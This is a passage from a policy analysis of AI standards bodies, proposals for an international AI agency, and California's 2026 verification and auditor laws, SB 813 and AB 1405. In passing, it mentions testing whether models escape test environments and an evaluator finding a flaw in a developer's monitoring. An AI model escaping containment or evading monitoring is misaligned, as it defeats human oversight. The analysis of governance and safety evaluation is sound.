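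None of the five bodies has everything a coordinator needs: a mandate that covers the work, members whom guideline issuers trust, enough speed to keep up with AI, and some way to make others follow its conclusions.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Speed | Power to make others follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC joint committee | International AI standards | 45 participating countries and 25 observers | 18 to 36 months per standard | Indirect, when governments or customers require a standard |
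| European committee | Standards for the AI Act | Organisations from more than 20 countries | More than a year behind its first deadline | Strong within the EU, once the European Commission approves a standard |
| CAISI | Testing and voluntary guidelines for the United States | One government | Needs no international vote | Little formal power, but close contact with developers |
| ITU | Telecommunications standards, and bringing countries together | Nearly every country, plus companies and universities | Slow where many members must agree | None unless governments adopt its standards |
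| Frontier Model Forum | Safety research and shared practices | Six developers at the end of 2024 | As fast as its members can agree | No formal power, but its members control the models |

### The ISO and IEC joint committee

The joint committee, SC 42, has the broadest technical mandate of the five and produced ISO/IEC 42001. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts about how well such committees could handle advanced AI, using fairness in language models as a test case. The experts mostly respected the international standards bodies for their careful procedures and wide membership. One said the AI standards process was the most diverse they had joined.

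Formal membership is a poor guide to who does the work, however. Each country has one vote, but a multinational company can place its experts on several national committees and influence several votes. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures, which is about as long as the quickest standards take to write.

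The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the main complaints in starker terms. It reports that standards often take 18 to 36 months and that staff from the largest technology companies attend "up to 80 hours a week". Both figures come from Roberts and Ziosi. The first reflects the 18-, 24- or 36-month timetables that ISO offers its projects, so it is closer to a target than to an average. The second describes a real imbalance but does not measure it, because it comes from a single interviewee, who contrasted people these companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five.

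Involvement also varies among big companies. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced developers were largely absent. These developers had no tradition of writing standards and little reason to start, since their models work well without them. Some large firms therefore have too much influence over the committee, which gets too little knowledge from the firms that build frontier models.

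Wider participation can also make questions harder to settle. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions the committee had almost settled. A coordinator that consulted hundreds of organisations, as Marchant and Wallach wanted, would face the same problem, although it would not need them all to agree.

National law also limits what an international committee can reconcile. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most successful group's rate. If half of the most successful group's applicants get an interview, at least 40% of every other group's should too. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. A coordinator could record that conflict but could not remove it by rewording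 the standard.

The committee's power comes mostly from governments and customers that use its standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, but they can depart from standards that would be ineffective or unsuitable for their aims. Customers can also demand certificates. Nevertheless, Roberts and Ziosi found that few organisations had adopted AI standards and that many people felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents.

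### The European committee and its delays

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It has much more power than its international counterpart because companies that follow its standards can gain a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act. For the same reason, its delays have had serious consequences.

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reproduces JTC 21's timeline. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2026. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to begin that same month, so companies would have had no time to prepare even if the committee had met the new date. The committee blamed the delay on technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the arrival of many experts who had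 never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and adds that some of the Act's requirements are not covered by any existing international work.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, under which a late standard could skip the final formal vote if it did well in its public consultation. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then leave comments from the consultation for the standard's next version. A small company that found a serious problem during the consultation might therefore have to follow the flawed text for some time.

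CEN and CENELEC adopted one of the main standards, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). That was three years and two months after the Commission's first request. The standard has no legal effect until the Commission approves it. Its entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from just before adoption, was labelled "Not Harmonized".

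Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to a briefing the European Parliamentary Research Service updated in October. The delay helps companies but postpones the law's intended protection.

Such delays may shorten under a broader reform that the Commission proposed in October 2026, which would cut the average time to develop a European standard, across all fields, from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that other standards organisations could contribute when a need was urgent or highly specialised. An Expert Centre on European Standardisation would coordinate work across policy areas. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the plan. Even four years is a long time in AI, since work that started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November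 2022 would have finished in November 2026.

The committee's membership is as controversial as its speed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. These shares suggest that proposals that suit business would win support more easily. But they don't show who shaped the text, and a small manufacturer may disagree with Google as strongly as any campaigner does.

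Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission was not making the process open enough. The Commission replied that seven of its officials attended the committee as non-voting observers and advisers, and that it reviewed the finished standards itself. It must also receive a report every six months on whether smaller firms and civil society can take part effectively. But the Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for, so it would struggle to check such a report. On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

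### CAISI, the ITU and the Frontier Model Forum

CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards institute whose risk framework is the starting point for many crosswalks. The Commerce Department created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute and changing its priorities. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write guidelines. It therefore has technical staff and experience comparing documents, and it can publish guidance without waiting for dozens of countries to vote.

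NIST has also tried to speed up the formal process with "zero drafts". It gathers comments on an early text from a broad range of people, then passes the result to the standards committees. Some civil-society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them real influence, but commenting on a draft takes much less time than joining a committee.

CAISI's main difficulty is neutrality. The Commerce Department tasked it with defending American technology against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, so a European or Chinese organisation would have reason to wonder whether CAISI had judged its guideline fairly. The federal draft bill would give CAISI real power by letting it license assessors, but only within the United States.

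By contrast, the ITU's strength is that nearly every country belongs to it, including many that have no frontier developers and little influence elsewhere. It works with ISO and the IEC on a shared database of AI standards, the inventory that a coordinator would need first. The three also held an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025.

The ITU's own AI standards mostly concern networks. Some in its 2025 report, for example, define how machine learning fits into 5G systems or how to rate a network's "intelligence". The ITU is a good place to find out what countries want from AI guidelines, but it has much less experience testing whether a model would break out of a test environment.

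That experience is concentrated among the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It also has some contact with the formal system through its executive director, Chris Meserole, who joined an ITU panel about which standards would do most to advance AI governance.

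The Forum's members could adopt a common incident log next month, since they run the models and employ the engineers. But the Forum answers to its members and has no authority over developers outside it or over the governments and professional bodies that issue most guidelines. The Accord's regular meetings are similarly limited.

Roberts and Ziosi recommend dividing the work between slow and fast organisations. Standards bodies would cover management practices and problems that experts understand well, while safety institutes and industry groups would write detailed technical specifications that change often. For the hacking criteria, SC 42 could standardise the access list and the incident log, while CAISI and the Forum developed the behaviour test. SC 42 already has formal links with the industry groups MLCommons and Partnership on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found its links with the safety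 institutes weak.

This arrangement would also need a coordinator. If the international standard refers to the latest behaviour test, and CAISI and the Forum publish different tests, certification bodies have to know which one counts.

### A new international body or better links

Some people want to replace much of this patchwork with a single organisation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, have called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) recommends that the European Union lead such an organisation because of its experience as a regulator and its credibility abroad. The organisation's main purpose would be to prevent disasters involving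 autonomous AI or the malicious use of frontier systems.

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018. In 2019, Peter Cihon argued in *Standards for AI Governance* for working through existing bodies such as ISO and the IEEE. Their standards could spread good practice across borders because companies and governments already had reasons to follow them. Cihon urged leading AI developers to take part, so their absence from the committee in 2025 is disappointing.

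*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) drew lessons from the history of international organisations. A central body can reduce duplication and stop countries and companies from choosing the most convenient forum, but it can also be slow and hard to reform. The paper concluded that much depends on how the body is designed, and that a bad one could be worse than none.

More recent opponents have focused on politics. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue that the most ambitious proposals do not fit current geopolitics and institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers some fragmentation inevitable and points to the main powers' different traditions in internet policy: the United States leaves more to the market, the EU emphasises rights and China emphasises state control. A world body would have to choose one of these traditions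 or find wording vague enough for all three. Vague wording would recreate the problem that criteria are meant to solve.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further and defend fragmentation as an advantage. They argue that if one forum stalls, others can continue, and that when two forums duplicate each other, people can learn which approach works better. Allies can also cooperate more closely in small groups than in any organisation that includes both the United States and China. They use the internet as a model because a loose collection of organisations maintains its technical rules without a central governing body.

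Roberts and Ziosi's work helps explain a weakness in the comparison with the internet. Networks that use incompatible protocols cannot exchange messages, so their operators want common rules. A developer loses nothing immediately if its safety tests differ from a competitor's, and it may save money if its own are easier. Loose cooperation is therefore less likely to produce strict safety rules than it was to produce a working internet. Kerry and colleagues do accept that AI raises a much broader set of policy questions, and that the internet's early designers left security problems for others to fix.

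Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN should update its existing institutions, because AI raises such different issues in different fields that one agency is unlikely to handle them all well.

Much of the dispute over a world AI agency is about inspecting laboratories rather than reconciling voluntary guidelines. Inspectors need a treaty, because countries will not otherwise let foreigners examine their laboratories, but a committee that compares published guidelines needs only a modest budget, competent staff and a reputation for fairness. The geopolitical objections to an agency are therefore much weaker when applied to a coordinating committee. They still have some force, because a committee close to one government might struggle to obtain another's confidential documents.

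Fast-moving events revive the case for a stronger body. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* points out that there is no comprehensive international registry of AI incidents, and a coordinator would be well suited to keeping one. But The Geneva Observer's *AI's Pugwash Moment* argues that such a hub can only gather information, not act swiftly on it. If the registry showed the same model entering hospital systems in three countries, somebody with legal authority would still have to make the developer withdraw it. A coordinator could at most agree with governments beforehand on whom to call.

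### If developers run the coordinator

Developers are the most likely source of money and expertise for a coordinating body, and the Frontier Model Forum could start immediately. But it might define good practice as whatever its members already do.

Even acting in good faith, the Forum could write a guideline that omits measures none of its members takes. Suppose it collected every member's best practice, such as one company's excellent incident log and another's strong barriers. The resulting guideline would be stricter than any single company's, but it would still leave out measures such as letting outsiders make unannounced inspections of unreleased models. No member would have experience of such inspections, and every member would have a reason to think them impractical. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, written by a trade association, had a similar weakness.

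Developers can reply that outsiders do not know enough to do the job. METR, for example, needed access similar to an employee's to find the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. People who have never worked with such systems might write criteria that are useless or impossible to meet. Marchant and Wallach similarly argue in *Issues in Science and Technology* that companies make many of the important decisions about a new technology internally, so a committee without them would lack both information and influence.

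This is a good argument for consulting developers, but a weaker one for letting them decide. The Commission's officials already advise the European committee without voting, and developers' engineers could advise a coordinator on the same terms. Developers could also fund a coordinator without controlling it. Marchant and Wallach mention industries, including mobile phones, that paid for safety research through an intermediary whose neutral experts decided how to spend the funds. Government institutes and independent evaluators are also slowly building their own technical knowledge.

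A coordinator could make capture easier to spot by adding a column to its crosswalks that lists which developers already met each requirement when it was adopted. If every member of the Forum already met every requirement, readers would know that the guideline had changed nothing. That might be reasonable for a first edition, but it would be hard to defend in a third.

How much developers need to be involved also depends on the subject. Law firms and research organisations compared the incident rules in California and New York without help from a developer's engineers, and a coordinator could handle definitions, deadlines and record-keeping the same way. It would need the engineers mainly for barriers and behaviour tests, where it could ask government testers and independent evaluators to check the engineers' advice.

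## California's 2026 laws on independent AI verification

On 9 September 2026, 20 days before the Accord, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 covers organisations that assess how risky an AI system is, and AB 1405 covers auditors who check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Earlier versions of SB 813 combined verification with a state commission that would compare existing guidelines, but the signed version creates neither a certificate nor a commission.

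State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and its official sponsor was Fathom, the non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). The bill began in February 2025 as a proposal on how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records, but McNerney replaced that text a month later. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB813* (2026), shows that the last of eight amendments came on 26 August 2026, four days before the final votes.

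| Version | Who would approve assessors | What the state would do with existing guidelines | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | No role | A certificate is a defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | No role | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A state commission | Compare them and report gaps | None stated |
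| June 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Evaluate them and write two levels of state standard | None stated until July, when an audit became relevant evidence |
| Signed, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Consider them when setting criteria for assessors | An audit is relevant evidence |

### A certificate as a legal defence

Under the version of 26 March 2025, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Applicants would have had to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act autonomously or escape. The Attorney General could approve or reject a plan but not change it. A designated organisation would have certified developers that took "heightened care" and followed best practices.

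In return, a certificate that was valid when an injury occurred would have been a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill called this "near total immunity". It imagined a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The committee also thought the rule would discourage companies from looking for faults, because doing so might create evidence that they had caused harm knowingly.

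The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that a special defence was unnecessary. Courts can already consider whether a defendant followed a good industry standard, and can decide that a standard was too weak.

McNerney agreed to amendments, and the 1 May version replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. A court could set the presumption aside if it found admissible evidence against it. In the earlier example of the clinic that lost its records, the engineer's warning email might have been enough to do this. The amendments also clarified that certificates would cover particular models and applications, not whole companies. The Senate Appropriations Committee still held the bill back on 23 May.

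### A commission that would compare guidelines

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without any rule on lawsuits. The new version created an eight-member California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would designate IVOs. As in the Minnesota bill, each IVO would verify models against its own definition of acceptable risk. If a verified model caused the kind of harm an IVO was supposed to prevent, the commission could revoke the IVO's designation but would not have to.

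This version came closest to combining the two remedies. The commission would designate assessors, compare the standards, testing methods and certification frameworks that IVOs and others had developed, and identify subjects that needed new ones. It would also keep a public registry of IVOs and their standards, advise state agencies on buying AI, and report to the legislature every two years on gaps and emerging risks. Marchant and Wallach had wanted their coordinating committee to do similar work, but not to decide who could act as an assessor.

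The commission's independence rules would have barred members from working for an AI developer, owning its shares except through a fund, or taking a job with an IVO for a year after leaving the commission. Members would have received $100 for each day of official work, which suggests that legislators expected a part-time body. Comparing hundreds of guidelines and keeping the results up to date would have required a substantial staff in addition to the members.

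### The June version

The Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7, but McNerney rewrote it in the Assembly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version of 16 June gave the commission seven members:

- a representative of an AI business with more than 100 workers
- a representative of an AI business with fewer than 100 workers
- an academic who had researched AI safety
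- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers' interests
- the president of the state accountancy board, or a substitute
- the Attorney General, or a substitute

The governor would have appointed the first five members. Encode, an advocacy group, worried that this gave one branch of government too much influence, so a July amendment let each house of the legislature choose one member. The amendment also reversed the January rules on independence. It dropped the ban on members from AI companies and reserved two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. This would have given the commission more practical knowledge, but it would also have let companies help write the standards for their own assessments.

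The commission had to evaluate guidelines from government agencies, standards organisations, auditors, AI companies and independent experts. It would then write its own standards at two levels.

A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether a system met the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard" would test whether it substantially exceeded them, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. For example, California already requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An auditor applying a minimum standard might confirm that the protocol exists and that the chatbot follows it. An advanced standard could require evidence that the chatbot recognises most users in danger, including those who never mention suicide directly. Ordinary auditors could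 have checked compliance with the minimum standard, while IVOs would have specialised in the advanced one.

Each published standard would state the law and kind of AI it applied to, its level, and when the commission adopted and last revised it. Independent experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. The commission could also have run voluntary pilots to see how well the standards worked.

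The bill listed five factors for deciding whether to suspend or remove an auditor: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, and conduct that cast doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. Harm caused by a system the auditor had approved was no longer a separate ground. This was fairer to careful auditors, since even a good audit can miss a fault. But the commission would have had to find evidence of poor work, which is harder than noticing that an approved system had hurt someone.

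The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This would have been less of a problem for Marchant and Wallach's committee, because comparing guidelines takes less specialised knowledge than writing standards for every industry. TechNet, a technology trade association, pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that each state would define best practice differently.

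The commission might also have needed to coordinate with California's Department of Technology, which already recommends updates to legal definitions under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the department expected the commission to produce competing recommendations and to consult many of the same people. The committee also estimated that continuing costs for staff, outside experts and formal rulemaking were likely to reach tens of millions of dollars.

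### What the August amendments changed

On 24 August, McNerney removed the commission and both levels of state standard. He gave the duty to set criteria for IVOs to the Government Operations Agency, a state department that oversees administration and technology. The cost and the opposition may both have contributed to the change.

The new version stated explicitly that no company had to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. It added cybersecurity lapses to the factors to consider when deciding whether to remove an IVO. It also required working groups that included AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

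Two days later, another amendment changed the rules on independence. The text of 24 August had defined an IVO as an organisation with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. A strict reading could have excluded an assessor that earned most of its income from one developer. The final text drops the word "financial" and lets a developer pay an IVO "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO must also manage its conflicts of interest and make sure financial relationships do not affect its judgement. The amendment makes it easier to find assessors, but the developer still chooses and pays the IVO, as under the Accord.

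The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and no senator voted against it.

### SB 813 as signed

By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them. The signed text of SB 813 defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess.

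The law sets no date for the first designation. It does not require an IVO to issue certificates, test a particular model or publish its findings about a developer. The earlier versions would have made IVOs certify AI systems. The signed law is closer to accreditation, because the state approves the assessor and leaves the assessment to a private contract.

IVOs will have to send annual reports to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after designation. The reports will describe an IVO's standards and methods, along with any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. They do not have to include results for individual developers. An IVO may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

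An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Another clause, however, lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. That clause seems intended to admit organisations such as METR, which mainly test models and examine risks, but a strict reading of the definition could exclude them. The agency will have to settle whether such organisations qualify when it writes its criteria.

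Little of the coordinating role remains. The agency must consider existing guidelines when it writes the criteria for IVOs, and align the criteria with established auditing standards where practicable. It must try to avoid duplication, for example by accepting reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, which is a limited form of mutual recognition. The working groups will help identify standards, and the agency will report their findings to the legislature. But nobody has to publish a crosswalk of the guidelines that developers follow, or tell a company what to do when two guidelines conflict.

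The amendment of 26 August left the rule on lawsuits unchanged. In a case over harm caused by AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is the weakest of the three kinds of legal protection in the clinic example. Failing to follow an identified standard does not by itself create liability.

Under the rule, the fact that an audit took place is relevant, whether the results were good or bad. Until 24 August the rule covered audits "on the system or model" at issue, but the signed law omits those words. A developer might therefore rely on an audit of its general controls that did not cover the agent that broke into the clinic, and the clinic would have to explain to the jury why that mattered.

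### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the people who carry out "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The signed text requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

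The registration rule could apply to some audits under voluntary guidelines. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor who checks whether a developer does so would probably need to register. An auditor working under the Accord might also need to register if the controls it examined were also needed to comply with SB 53. Someone who tests only whether a model can design a weapon might not need to register, because that tests the model's abilities.

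Auditors register by submitting contact details, any certifications they hold, the California laws they audit against, a description of their services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards they use and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy. Registration does not require an examination, and the agency publishes the submitted information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The registry will therefore help customers compare auditors, but being listed is weak evidence of competence.

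The law relies more on rules of conduct. A registered auditor must be independent of the company and may not have a financial, business or employment relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. A reasonable audit fee does not count. Auditors may not assess controls that they designed or operated, which addresses Desai's concern about evaluators who judge their own work. The audit team must collectively have the necessary skills.

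The rules on changing jobs are stricter for people moving from a developer to an audit firm than for those moving the other way. An audit firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit, but may do so as soon as that work ends. An earlier version of the rules also barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months afterwards.

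Licensed accountants and accounting firms can follow their profession's own rules on reports and independence instead. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state accountancy board for investigation. This avoids duplicate regulation but means two auditors doing the same work may answer to different bodies.

AB 1405 also protects whistleblowers inside audit firms. A registered auditor may not stop employees from telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that they have reasonable cause to believe the firm is breaking the law, or punish them for doing so. For example, an employee could report a manager who altered an audit result. The rule does not cover a developer's employee who reports that the company misled its auditor, though other laws might.

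After an audit, the auditor must give the company a signed report covering the audit's scope, its results and any suggested corrections. The report must also state what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. The auditor does not have to give the report to anyone else, and the company can keep it private.

If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and can refer it to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fines. Its enforcement clause covers only registered auditors, so the state would probably have to rely on other laws to punish an unregistered one.

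Fees will support the registry and may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the programme. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors registered, each would have to pay $100,000 a year to cover the whole cost. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small group of specialists might not be able to. The legislature could avoid the problem by paying for part of the programme from general taxes.

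### The case for the laws

Fathom defended an earlier version of SB 813 by arguing that independent verification organisations (IVOs) could update their methods as quickly as AI changes, that experts would set the standards, that verified companies would gain an advantage over competitors, and that other states could recognise the same verification.

The first two arguments still mostly hold after the amendments, because an IVO can revise its tests without waiting for a new law. The promised commercial advantage is less certain, because the law creates no official mark for a verified developer, so customers will have to learn what each IVO's approval means. Recognition by other states would require those states to agree.

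Anthropic supported the final version and stressed how the two laws differ. It wrote that ordinary audits assess a company's internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to assess the advanced models themselves and "check the homework" of their developers. Anthropic also repeated its call for mandatory outside evaluation.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It had supported the Illinois audit law, but it does not appear in CalMatters' list of positions on SB 813. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed the bill, but an association's members often disagree, so OpenAI may not have shared the objections.

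### The objections and the final text

In a letter to McNerney on 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the removal of the commission and the state standards but continued to oppose the bill. It remained opposed after the last amendments the next day.

Its first objection was that the bill came too early. Methods for auditing AI are still developing, and California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside check. The association thought the state should make that decision before regulating the organisations that might do the checking. The final text does not address this objection, although it gives the agency until 2028 to write its criteria.

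Still, legislators have a good reason to start with the assessors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several AI bills, including SB 53, that had lost their audit requirements. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and professional rules. If legislators must wait for a profession before requiring audits, and for an audit requirement before regulating the profession, they can neither require audits nor regulate auditors.

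The association also considered the qualifications for IVOs too weak, because the bill did not require experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. The last amendments partly addressed this. Applicants must now provide evidence of their competence, and the agency must consider whether they meet the criteria, not just whether they are capable of meeting them. But the law still sets no minimum experience and does not require accreditation, so how much designation means will depend on the agency's criteria.

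A third objection was that California might depart from international standards. The law requires the agency to consider those standards and align with them where practicable, but the agency does not have to adopt them. This partly answers the objection and is probably sensible, because the accreditation rules for ISO/IEC 42001 do not cover tests of frontier models.

The association's fourth objection was that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. If a jury may hear that one developer had an audit, a competitor may feel that it needs one too. The association asked for a clause stating that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final text only partly answers the objection. It confirms that audits are voluntary and that failure to follow a standard does not by itself create liability, but it omits the requested clause and leaves open who formally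 identifies a standard and how a court should decide whether one applies. People who want more audits may welcome the pressure, but companies should at least be able to find out which standards count.

Finally, the association preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments, in which a company studies how its AI might cause harm. These have the same strengths and weaknesses as self-certification, and SB 813 does not prevent companies from using them alongside independent checks.

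### What California can confirm about a developer

As of December 2026, no one can yet use either law to verify a developer's conduct, so a company cannot base a claim of "California-verified" AI on them. The agency has yet to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the registry of auditors may not open for another two years. Customers can read the safety framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, but it is the developer's own account.

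Suppose that in 2029 a hospital group wants to know whether a developer keeps its models inside their test environments. The group can look up the developer's auditor in the registry and see which standards the auditor uses. If the state has designated any IVOs by then, the group can also learn what qualifications they needed. But it will not find a public list of the developers that passed, because neither law creates one.

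The hospital group would have to ask the developer for the audit report. If the developer agreed, the report's description of its scope and limitations would show whether the auditor had examined the test environments. If the developer refused, the group could not tell whether the report was unfavourable, contained trade secrets or did not exist.
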